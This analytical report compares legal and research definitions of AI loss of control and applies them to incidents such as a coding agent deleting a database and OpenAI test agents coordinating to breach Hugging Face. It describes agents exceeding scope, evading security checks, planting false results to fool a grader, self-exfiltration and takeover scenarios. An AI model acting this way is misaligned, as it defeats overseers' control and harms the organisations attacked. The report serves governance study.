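Self-exfiltration is the clearest case of a model escaping that the Code covers. The glossary defines it broadly enough to include "access or transfer of weights" from secure storage by the model itself, so opening the weight files might count even if the model doesn't copy them anywhere.

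Loss of control does not by itself start a reporting deadline. Suppose an agent ignores every stop command for six hours, until engineers cut the power. It has not touched its weights, attacked a computer, hurt anyone or done any other damage. This fits the definition of loss of control quite well, but for reporting purposes it is probably a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline, but the company must take them into account when it identifies risks. If they suggest that the risk is no longer acceptable, the company may have to revise its framework or its report on the model.

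A serious incident may require harm, although the list suggests otherwise. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Code accepts that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. If a company's model had copied its weights to an outside server and done nothing more, the company could argue that nothing serious had followed. The Code's explicit mention of self-exfiltration is strong evidence against that argument, and a cautious company would report the copying.

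The Code has no general exemption for tests, and its reporting duty covers the whole life of a model, including development before release. If a model under test copied its real weights out of secure storage, the five-day deadline would probably apply. The deadline would not apply if evaluators had put dummy files on a practice server and invited the model to take them, because nothing would have left secure storage. The company would still have to use the result in its assessment.

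Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a provider can't avoid them by declining to sign the Code.

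### California counts the injured

In the United States, state legislatures have acted first. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) includes California's law among several recent frameworks that reflect growing attention to loss of control in the United States and Europe.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses loss of control in two places, which require very different amounts of harm.

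The first is the definition of "catastrophic risk", which large developers must address in a published framework. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

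Evading control is therefore one possible cause of a catastrophe rather than a catastrophe in itself. A developer could foresee that its model might escape and still conclude that the law's definition didn't apply, if it saw no realistic way for the escape to injure 50 people or cost $1 billion. The definition concerns risk, so the harm doesn't need to have happened. Developers must also cover risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

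The second point is the "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state. There are four kinds:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

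This law doesn't define "loss of control", but one injury is enough for an incident to count as one. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harm. If a model copied itself to a rented server and harmed nobody, the developer would therefore have no duty to report it under the first three, whereas the EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting self-exfiltration.

That fourth kind excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. If researchers design a test to get a model to disable its monitor and it does so, the developer doesn't have to report it. If the same model secretly disables a monitor during an ordinary coding test, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the test was meant to measure coding. The developer would have to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

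The exclusion is sensible because developers would have a reason to avoid difficult tests if each successful one produced an incident report. But such tests also provide some of the best evidence about whether a model would deceive its developer, and the state receives this evidence only through the developer's general assessments. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

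New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was broader in that it counted a model acting on its own initiative, without a user's request, as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That test would have covered a harmless escape more easily, because it required neither an injury nor deception of the developer.

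### A broader American bill and a Chinese warning

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, takes almost the opposite approach to California's. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy the most advanced models without taking part.

The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" through a list of behaviours, any one of which is enough. They include acting contrary to instructions, breaking rules set by the system's designers or operators, working beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals and subverting shutdown mechanisms. Harm appears only in the last item, unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity".

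Taken literally, the definition covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. The chatbot has disobeyed an instruction, but nobody has lost control of anything. A regulator would presumably ignore such cases, and the bill's focus on very large models limits how often they would arise. Still, the definition does little to separate ordinary errors from the events the bill is meant to address. Its breadth would let officials act on a warning sign, such as a model resisting shutdown in a laboratory, before anyone gets hurt. The bill doesn't exclude behaviour during tests, and its main purpose is testing.

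China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, also from September 2025, is guidance from a national cybersecurity standards committee, not a statute. One of its principles is to prevent loss of control. It warns that future AI systems might obtain outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

The EU Code also lists several of these causes, but it refers to self-reasoning instead of self-awareness. Self-reasoning is a model's ability to reason about itself, which evaluators can test without deciding whether the model is conscious. The Chinese framework doesn't tie its warning to a threshold or to an incident that companies must report, so it has less need to define exactly where loss of control begins.

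| Text | What triggers it | Must harm occur? | Does behaviour during tests count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, risk assessment | A model with systemic risk, whatever its record | No | Yes, as evidence |
| EU Code, incident reports | Listed events, including self-exfiltration | Usually; arguably not for self-exfiltration | Yes, if the event is real |
| California, catastrophic risk | A foreseeable risk of mass harm, with evasion of control as one route | No, but the possible harm must be very large | It can inform the assessment |
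| California, critical safety incident | Loss of control, or deception that subverts controls | Yes for loss of control; no for deception | Not deception in a test designed to elicit it |
| New York, as amended | Closely follows California | As in California | As in California |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any one of a list of behaviours, such as breaking rules | No, except under one item | Yes |
| China's framework 2.0 | No legal trigger | No | Not specified |

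## Must a loss of control be severe or irreversible to count?

California's reporting rule for loss of control requires an injury or a death, while the EU Code's definition doesn't require the loss to be harmful or permanent. Researchers also disagree, mostly about whether control must be hard to regain. Some reserve the term for cases where recovery would be very hard or impossible, while others would apply it to a failure that engineers could fix within a day.

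### Definitions that depend on recovery

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the term loss of control for cases where at least one general-purpose AI system ends up outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) used the same phrase for "advanced AI systems", such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as people at most intellectual work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the phrase but also covers slower losses of control that spread through society.

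The *International AI Safety Report* changed the wording of its definition in February 2026. The 2026 definition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

The older version left it unclear whether a loss of control counts if people later regain control. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, discuss a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. The AI resists removal, but people eventually take the machines offline, and recovery is slow. There was no clear path to regaining control during the lockout, though one turned out to exist. Under the 2026 wording, the scenario counts if recovery was "extremely costly", but the definition leaves open how costly that is, and for whom.

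Neither version requires great harm. The 2025 report said that losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic, and compared the problem to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. The newer definition is not limited to catastrophic and existential risks, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that it is. A footnote in the same paper accepts that cases where nobody can regain control will vary in severity.

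### Definitions for people who have to respond

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND report meant to help governments and developers plan for emergencies. It defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and "potentially catastrophic consequences". This is a weak test of severity, because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic. The definition doesn't require the loss of control to be irreversible, which suits the report's purpose, because emergency planners need to act while recovery is still possible. The report also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

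The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), describes loss of control as an AI system straying so far from its authorised limits that its operator can't "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. The word "revert" makes recovery part of the definition, but the institute uses it inconsistently. The report's introduction refers to an operator who can't return the system itself to a safe state, which is different from being unable to undo what the system did. The definition in the institute's *Q&A* on the report (2026) doesn't mention reverting anything.

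The difference matters because people may be able to stop an AI system easily and still be unable to repair the damage.

### The agent that deleted a database

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted an entire production database, the live data that a service runs on, despite explicit instructions not to make any changes. According to Stix and colleagues, regaining control of the agent was simple.

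Both versions of the Safety Report's definition therefore exclude the deletion. The 2026 report concluded that current AI systems did not pose immediate risks of loss of control, which would make little sense if such an incident counted. The Singapore definition excludes it for the same reason, and because a 2025 coding agent was far from AGI.

RAND's definition is harder to apply. Oversight failed to constrain the agent, but losing one company's data isn't a catastrophe. Whether the failure was "potentially" catastrophic depends on whether one considers only this database or also what the same agent might have deleted at a hospital. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's main definition, whether the incident counts may depend on the company having a backup, which has nothing to do with the AI system.

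Two hypothetical cases show the difference between severity and permanence. In the first, an agent cuts off a country's electricity. Engineers stop the agent within a minute but need two days to restore power. In the second, small copies of a model spread to thousands of home computers, where they do very little damage, but nobody can remove them all.

| Definition | Deleted database | Two-day blackout | Copies nobody can remove |
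|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 and 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No | No | Probably not, since the models are not advanced |
| Somani and colleagues | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Institute for Security and Technology, main definition | Only if nobody can restore the data | Probably not | Yes |

The blackout is by far the worst of the three, but the Safety Report's definition excludes it because people regained control of the agent at once. This is consistent, because a blackout, like a pandemic, can be a disaster without being a loss of control.

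Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. The outage may have been expensive, but the relevant cost under the 2026 definition is that of regaining control over the agent. Bollinger and colleagues treat the incident as an example of how loss of control could emerge, and say that nobody has yet confirmed a real-world case.

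### Apollo's three grades

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), Stix and colleagues treated loss of control as a matter of degree. They looked for suitable grades in the disasters that researchers had described.

They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about a particular outcome, and kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions: the EU Code's, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's, the Safety Report's or the Singapore Consensus's. This left 40 scenarios. They could estimate the economic damage for 12 of these, using either existing research on a similar disaster or their own rough calculation.

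Of the 12 scenarios, four end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve disruption of critical national infrastructure. The other four are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

Stix and colleagues plotted these scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. They compare stopping the harm to halting a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

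Both axes run from 0 to 100, and the score comes from the estimated damage in dollars:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The denominator, about 14.74, sets the top of the scale at $550 trillion. Damage of $1.4 billion has a logarithm of about 9.15 and scores 62, while damage of $100 million has a logarithm of 8 and scores about 54. Every tenfold increase in damage adds almost 7 points.

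The $1.4 billion figure separates the lowest grade from the next. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation.

"Deviation" falls below the threshold for loss of control because it causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

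Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict, and none were Deviations. Stix and colleagues inferred that "loss of control" does not cover events below the national threshold, which excludes every AI incident up to that time. They class the deleted database as a Deviation, along with a case where OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They accept that a literal reading of the EU Code could include both, but think its drafters meant something more serious.

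### Two axes and one number

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate to score each scenario's severity and persistence, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line and the graph has only one independent dimension.

They did this because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to estimate persistence separately. They also cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. But events with similar costs can last for very different lengths of time. For example, a failure that does $2 billion of damage in one afternoon scores 63. A nuisance that costs $1 million a day for ten years, about $3.65 billion in total, scores 65 and would be almost next to it on the graph.

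If the hypothetical model copies caused $10 million of damage in total, they would score about 47 for persistence and count as a Deviation, a grade for events that are easy to contain, even though nobody could ever remove them. The method therefore can't represent the kind of case the Safety Report illustrated with computer viruses.

The lower border is also more arbitrary than it looks. The same US assessment counted floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure as national-level events if they did at least $100 million of damage. A cyberattack in which an AI agent did $500 million of damage to power stations would be a national-level event by that standard, but a Deviation on Apollo's scale. Bounded loss of control also covers a nearly 400,000-fold range of damage, from $1.4 billion to almost $550 trillion.

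The number of extinction scenarios is weak evidence of how researchers use the term. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to quantify, so these scenarios were more likely to pass the last filter. A vaguer scenario, such as one in which people survive but permanently lose political power, would tend to fail it.

The inference that small events don't count is a more serious problem. Most of the 130 works didn't use the phrase "loss of control", so they are weak evidence of what it means. People who write about the future dangers of AI also have little reason to describe a deleted database in detail. Two of the four definitions were broad enough to include small events, yet no small events appeared, which slightly supports Apollo's inference. But this may only show that people write about the dangers that worry them most.

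Stix and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They say that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy, suggest measures of health or wellbeing as alternatives, and describe the upper boundary as illustrative. In their summary, they call the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp". They also warn that some Deviations may be early signs of something worse, which is a good reason to record them even if they don't count as loss of control.

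The grades are still useful, much more so than the scores, because a government would need different plans for a deleted database, a national emergency and human extinction, and it helps to have different words for them.

### Losing control without an incident

Apollo's method excludes human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, summarise the concern that humanity could lose power very gradually as society becomes more dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

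Suppose that banks, courts and ministries each hand more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and usually better. After 20 years, few people know how to make the decisions themselves, and any bank that tried to go back to human decisions would lose its customers. People have gradually lost much of their control over how their society runs, even though every system did what its owner asked.

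This case fits only half of the 2026 Safety Report's definition. Regaining control would be extremely costly, but the systems are probably not operating outside anyone's control, since each still follows its owner's instructions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a way to include such cases by arguing that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it.

Apollo's formula would also be hard to apply to this case, even if somebody supplied the missing detail. The economy might grow throughout the 20 years, leaving no economic damage to put into the formula. Stix and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty when they describe loss of control as a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to identify when people lost control.

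A company's safety framework or a law on reporting incidents can reasonably leave out gradual disempowerment, because a developer can't test one model for it and there is no date from which to count a reporting deadline. People also already depend on electricity and payment networks without calling this a loss of control. But it would be strange for researchers who care most about irreversibility to ignore it, because a society might find it harder to end this kind of dependence than to stop a single rogue system.

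Something similar could happen much faster inside one organisation. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI, security and intelligence, and found that human oversight tends to weaken as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never intended to give.

### Control as something an organisation has

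Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have long studied accidents in which every part worked as designed. One of their approaches is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and its method for finding hazards is called STPA. Barrett and colleagues apply both to AI.

In this approach, a controller keeps a process within safe limits by giving it commands and watching how it responds. In the Replit case, the developer was the controller, the agent and the database were the process, and the instruction not to change anything was a command. People lose control when the process goes outside its safe limits, whatever the cause. The cause might be a command that is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or in force for the wrong length of time. The controller might also misunderstand the process, or receive false or late information about it.

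STPA distinguishes a loss, such as a death, from a hazard, which is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Barrett and colleagues say that loss of control is more commonly treated as a hazard, although some researchers consider it a harm in itself. If it is a hazard, it doesn't need to have harmed anyone. For example, hospital staff who can't stop an agent from deleting records have a dangerous lack of control even if the agent hasn't deleted any.

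People might also be able to stop a system but be unwilling to. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an organisation that knows it should take an AI system offline but depends on it too heavily to do so. This organisation would still have control under most definitions, because they are based on what people are able to do. An engineer using STPA would record that nobody gave the necessary command.

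In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) add a time limit. They studied a hypothetical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. In their definition, people have lost control if they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A failure that is reversible in principle could therefore still count if people would reverse it too late. For example, if a monitor takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm and the agent needs two minutes to do the damage, even a stop command that works perfectly will come too late.

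Carlucci and colleagues also describe how control could weaken without anything breaking. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove alarms that had never caught a real problem, while reviewers face more and more code. Each change seems reasonable but reduces the margin for error. Reviewers might also read the agent's explanation before its code and then check only that the two match. Testing the model before release would not reveal any of these problems.

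The evidence for these patterns is limited. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and haven't confirmed that any of the patterns occur at a real company. One of their methods assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it is poorly suited to analyzing a model that does so. Barrett and colleagues examined only a simple arrangement with human controllers and don't settle whether their framework could apply to AGI. Both groups' methods are better suited to finding weaknesses than to deciding whether a particular incident counts as a loss of control.

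### Grading the warnings

The Institute for Security and Technology grades the evidence that loss of control is approaching using seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level rises as these appear more often and in more serious settings.

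| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with consistent patterns across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
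| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and large-scale harm that is hard to contain |

Only Level 5 closely resembles the Safety Report's idea of loss of control. The lower levels let people respond to warning signs without first agreeing on whether they have lost control, which fits the institute's view that the problem will probably emerge gradually.

The database deletion would be Level 2 on this scale if it were an isolated incident. Together with the AWS outage, it might be Level 3, if the two are similar enough to form a pattern. The institute reports that all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, academic research and real use, so Level 1 would be too low for the field.

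Level 4 is the hardest to apply because the institute's summary doesn't make clear whether all the listed evidence is required. If any one item is enough, a single 13-hour outage could reach Level 4 because it caused measurable harm. If every item is required, a model could cause serious damage in many places and stay at Level 3 because it never tried to hide anything.

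## Which definitions cover the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that AI agents being tested for hacking ability had acted against real organisations without permission. These cases are a harder test of the definitions than the deleted database and the cloud outage of 2025, because the agents did more and people took longer to notice.

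### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report on the incident that it ran the agents in sealed-off environments and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

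Most of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. These shares come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

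Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no model has solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it to communicate. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

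The agents quickly worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would check their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they thought it might hold information about how the grader worked.

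On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and shared them on the message board. The attack began the next day. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

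### Twelve days before containment

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed at around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

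On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. The company took the store offline, removed the credential the agents had shared, and blocked the routes they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet. OpenAI had repaired the store, but it had trained the research model while agents could use the store this way, and the training had rewarded some of the same habits.

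The attack on Hugging Face ended without OpenAI's intervention. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI received the decisive alarm on 19 July, when agents were breaking into other parts of its own network. On 20 July, 12 days after the agents had regained internet access, it connected these break-ins to the Hugging Face attack, told Hugging Face and began containment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

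Neither August report describes an agent copying its model's weights or launching copies of itself. OpenAI had started all the agents, and most ran for no more than a few days. But later agents built on their work. For example, the agent that set up the message board passed its notes to another with a much larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

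### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

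Wijk and colleagues also examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. These agents were pursuing their assigned task by forbidden means.

That description doesn't fit everything they did. Of the 100 agents, 21 said that helping other agents was one of their reasons. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents benefited from working together through an official tool. Neither report describes an ultimate goal beyond passing the tests, but some agents were clearly no longer trying to pass their own tests.

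These figures are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read over a thousand very long records. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators warn that it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

The agents' own reasoning shows that many of them knew they were hacking. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which wrote in July, before either report came out, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". In the same article, Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face says that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is more accurate, since the agents mostly explored and copied. The breach was serious for Hugging Face, but neither report mentions anyone being hurt.

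### The organisations that Claude breached

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which the aim is to break into a practice system. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a "configuration error" had given them access to the open internet. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model) wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation.

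The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic did not discover it until about three months later, after beginning a review on 23 July. It suspended all cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything either.

Such breaches were rare. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected, or about one in 23,500. But the models in those six runs were doing what Anthropic had asked, only against the wrong targets. The low rate mostly reflects how seldom the test environment exposed a real target, so it is weak evidence about the models' restraint.

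### AISI's tests and the Medicare files

AISI's incident began on 25 July, while it was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovery. AISI counted 19 actions that agents had taken against real people and organisations on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs.

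Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters. The agents therefore did not break out of anything. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. They also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

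The agents' attempts to attack people and organisations failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI says in its technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real. It is therefore hard to decide whether, in the most serious case, the agent deliberately deceived a real person or convincingly played a role in what it took to be an exercise.

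In another OpenAI case, one of the company's agents opened non-public Medicare files in Australia without permission in June, though this didn't become public until September. The incident was a breach of confidentiality, but it would fall outside most of the definitions because it involved no copying of the model, physical injury or struggle to regain control. Whether it meets the EU Code's definition depends on whether people could have reliably stopped or redirected the agent at the time.

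### The cases against the definitions

The verdicts below are this report's interpretations of each definition's wording, not findings by a regulator or developer, except for the Californian official's view in the first column.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, loss of control | Arguable, probably yes | No | Arguable, probably no |
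| EU Code, reportable incident | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable | No, probably a near miss |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | No | No |
| California (SB 53), critical safety incident | Arguable, though a state official says no | No | No |
| Apollo's grades | No, a Deviation | No, a Deviation | No, at most a Deviation |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | No, but some parts of it | No | No |
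| Google DeepMind's stealth threshold | Arguable, probably yes | Not shown | Arguable |

Under the EU Code's definition, people lose control of a model if they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. OpenAI could shut its agents down throughout, and did so once it understood what they were doing. It could direct them much less reliably. The agents ignored explicit limits on how to do their tasks, and the repairs of 5 July contained them for only about three days. OpenAI could argue that it had not lost any ability to control them, because it didn't try to use that ability between 8 and 20 July. That is a reasonable objection to calling the whole period a loss of control, but it doesn't explain why the earlier repairs failed.

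Anthropic's models followed their instructions, but people had let them run in the wrong place. AISI's agents exceeded their authorisation in about 8% of runs. On a literal reading, AISI did not reliably direct them, but it could easily stop them, and few people would say it had lost control of them.

**Reporting under the Code.** Hugging Face suffered what looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, for which the Code sets a five-day reporting deadline. The main doubt is whether European law covers models under test. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption would take precedence over the Code, but it would help OpenAI more with its unreleased research model than with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's breaches.

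OpenAI has reported at least one other incident to the European Commission. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The takeover was a much smaller event than the Hugging Face breach, so the filing suggests that OpenAI does not treat the reporting duty as limited to disasters. It doesn't show that the Commission considers the takeover a serious incident.

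The International AI Safety Report's definition most clearly excludes the OpenAI incident, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI rebuilt part of its infrastructure and gave up using a research model, which was expensive, but it was back in control within days of the alarm. The definition might have covered the incident if the agents had copied the model's weights to machines that OpenAI couldn't reach.

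Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law. LawAI, which studies law and AI, considers it "far from clear" whether the hack had to be reported under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Nobody was hurt, so the hack could qualify under the law only if the agents deceived the developer in a way that subverted its controls or monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found some evidence of this. Agents often reasoned about evading OpenAI's automated security checks, and they planted false results in about 7% of the records studied. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than deception.

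Two arguments support Snow's view. First, the planted results were small, obvious trials, and the agents targeted the grader, not OpenAI's staff. Second, the law requires the deception to show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, and cheating on a test is far from the mass harm the law is meant to prevent. However, Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and the investigators published their evidence about tampering. A developer or regulator with that evidence could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

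The other two cases are easier because neither caused a known injury, and the available accounts don't describe models deceiving their developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now supports a stricter version of California's AI law.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests damage close to Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold, so Apollo's scale gives an attack by 700 agents the same grade as an agent that made a purchase its user hadn't asked for. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels distinguish these incidents better. The Hugging Face attack involved deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources and measurable harm, which are three of the signs the institute looks for at Level 4, its second-highest level.

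The American bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defines loss of control much more broadly. It includes an AI working beyond the intended scope, so it would cover the Hugging Face incident, all three of Anthropic's breaches and AISI's 19 actions.

**Replication.** OpenAI's agents showed several parts of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They took over other people's computing resources, adapted when OpenAI closed a route, and kept their project going after individual agents had stopped. They didn't copy themselves, and didn't need to, because OpenAI was already running tens of thousands of agents at once. Tests of whether agents can copy themselves would miss a group that forms among copies the developer has made.

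**Google DeepMind's stealth threshold** applies to a model's abilities, so an incident can be evidence that a model has reached it but can't itself cross it. OpenAI's agents used details of their surroundings very effectively and got around the barriers meant to isolate them. They were not especially quiet, since they set off alarms and crashed a server. But after July, it would be hard to rule out that OpenAI's research model could significantly undermine human control without additional safeguards, and a model reaches the threshold if this can't be ruled out.

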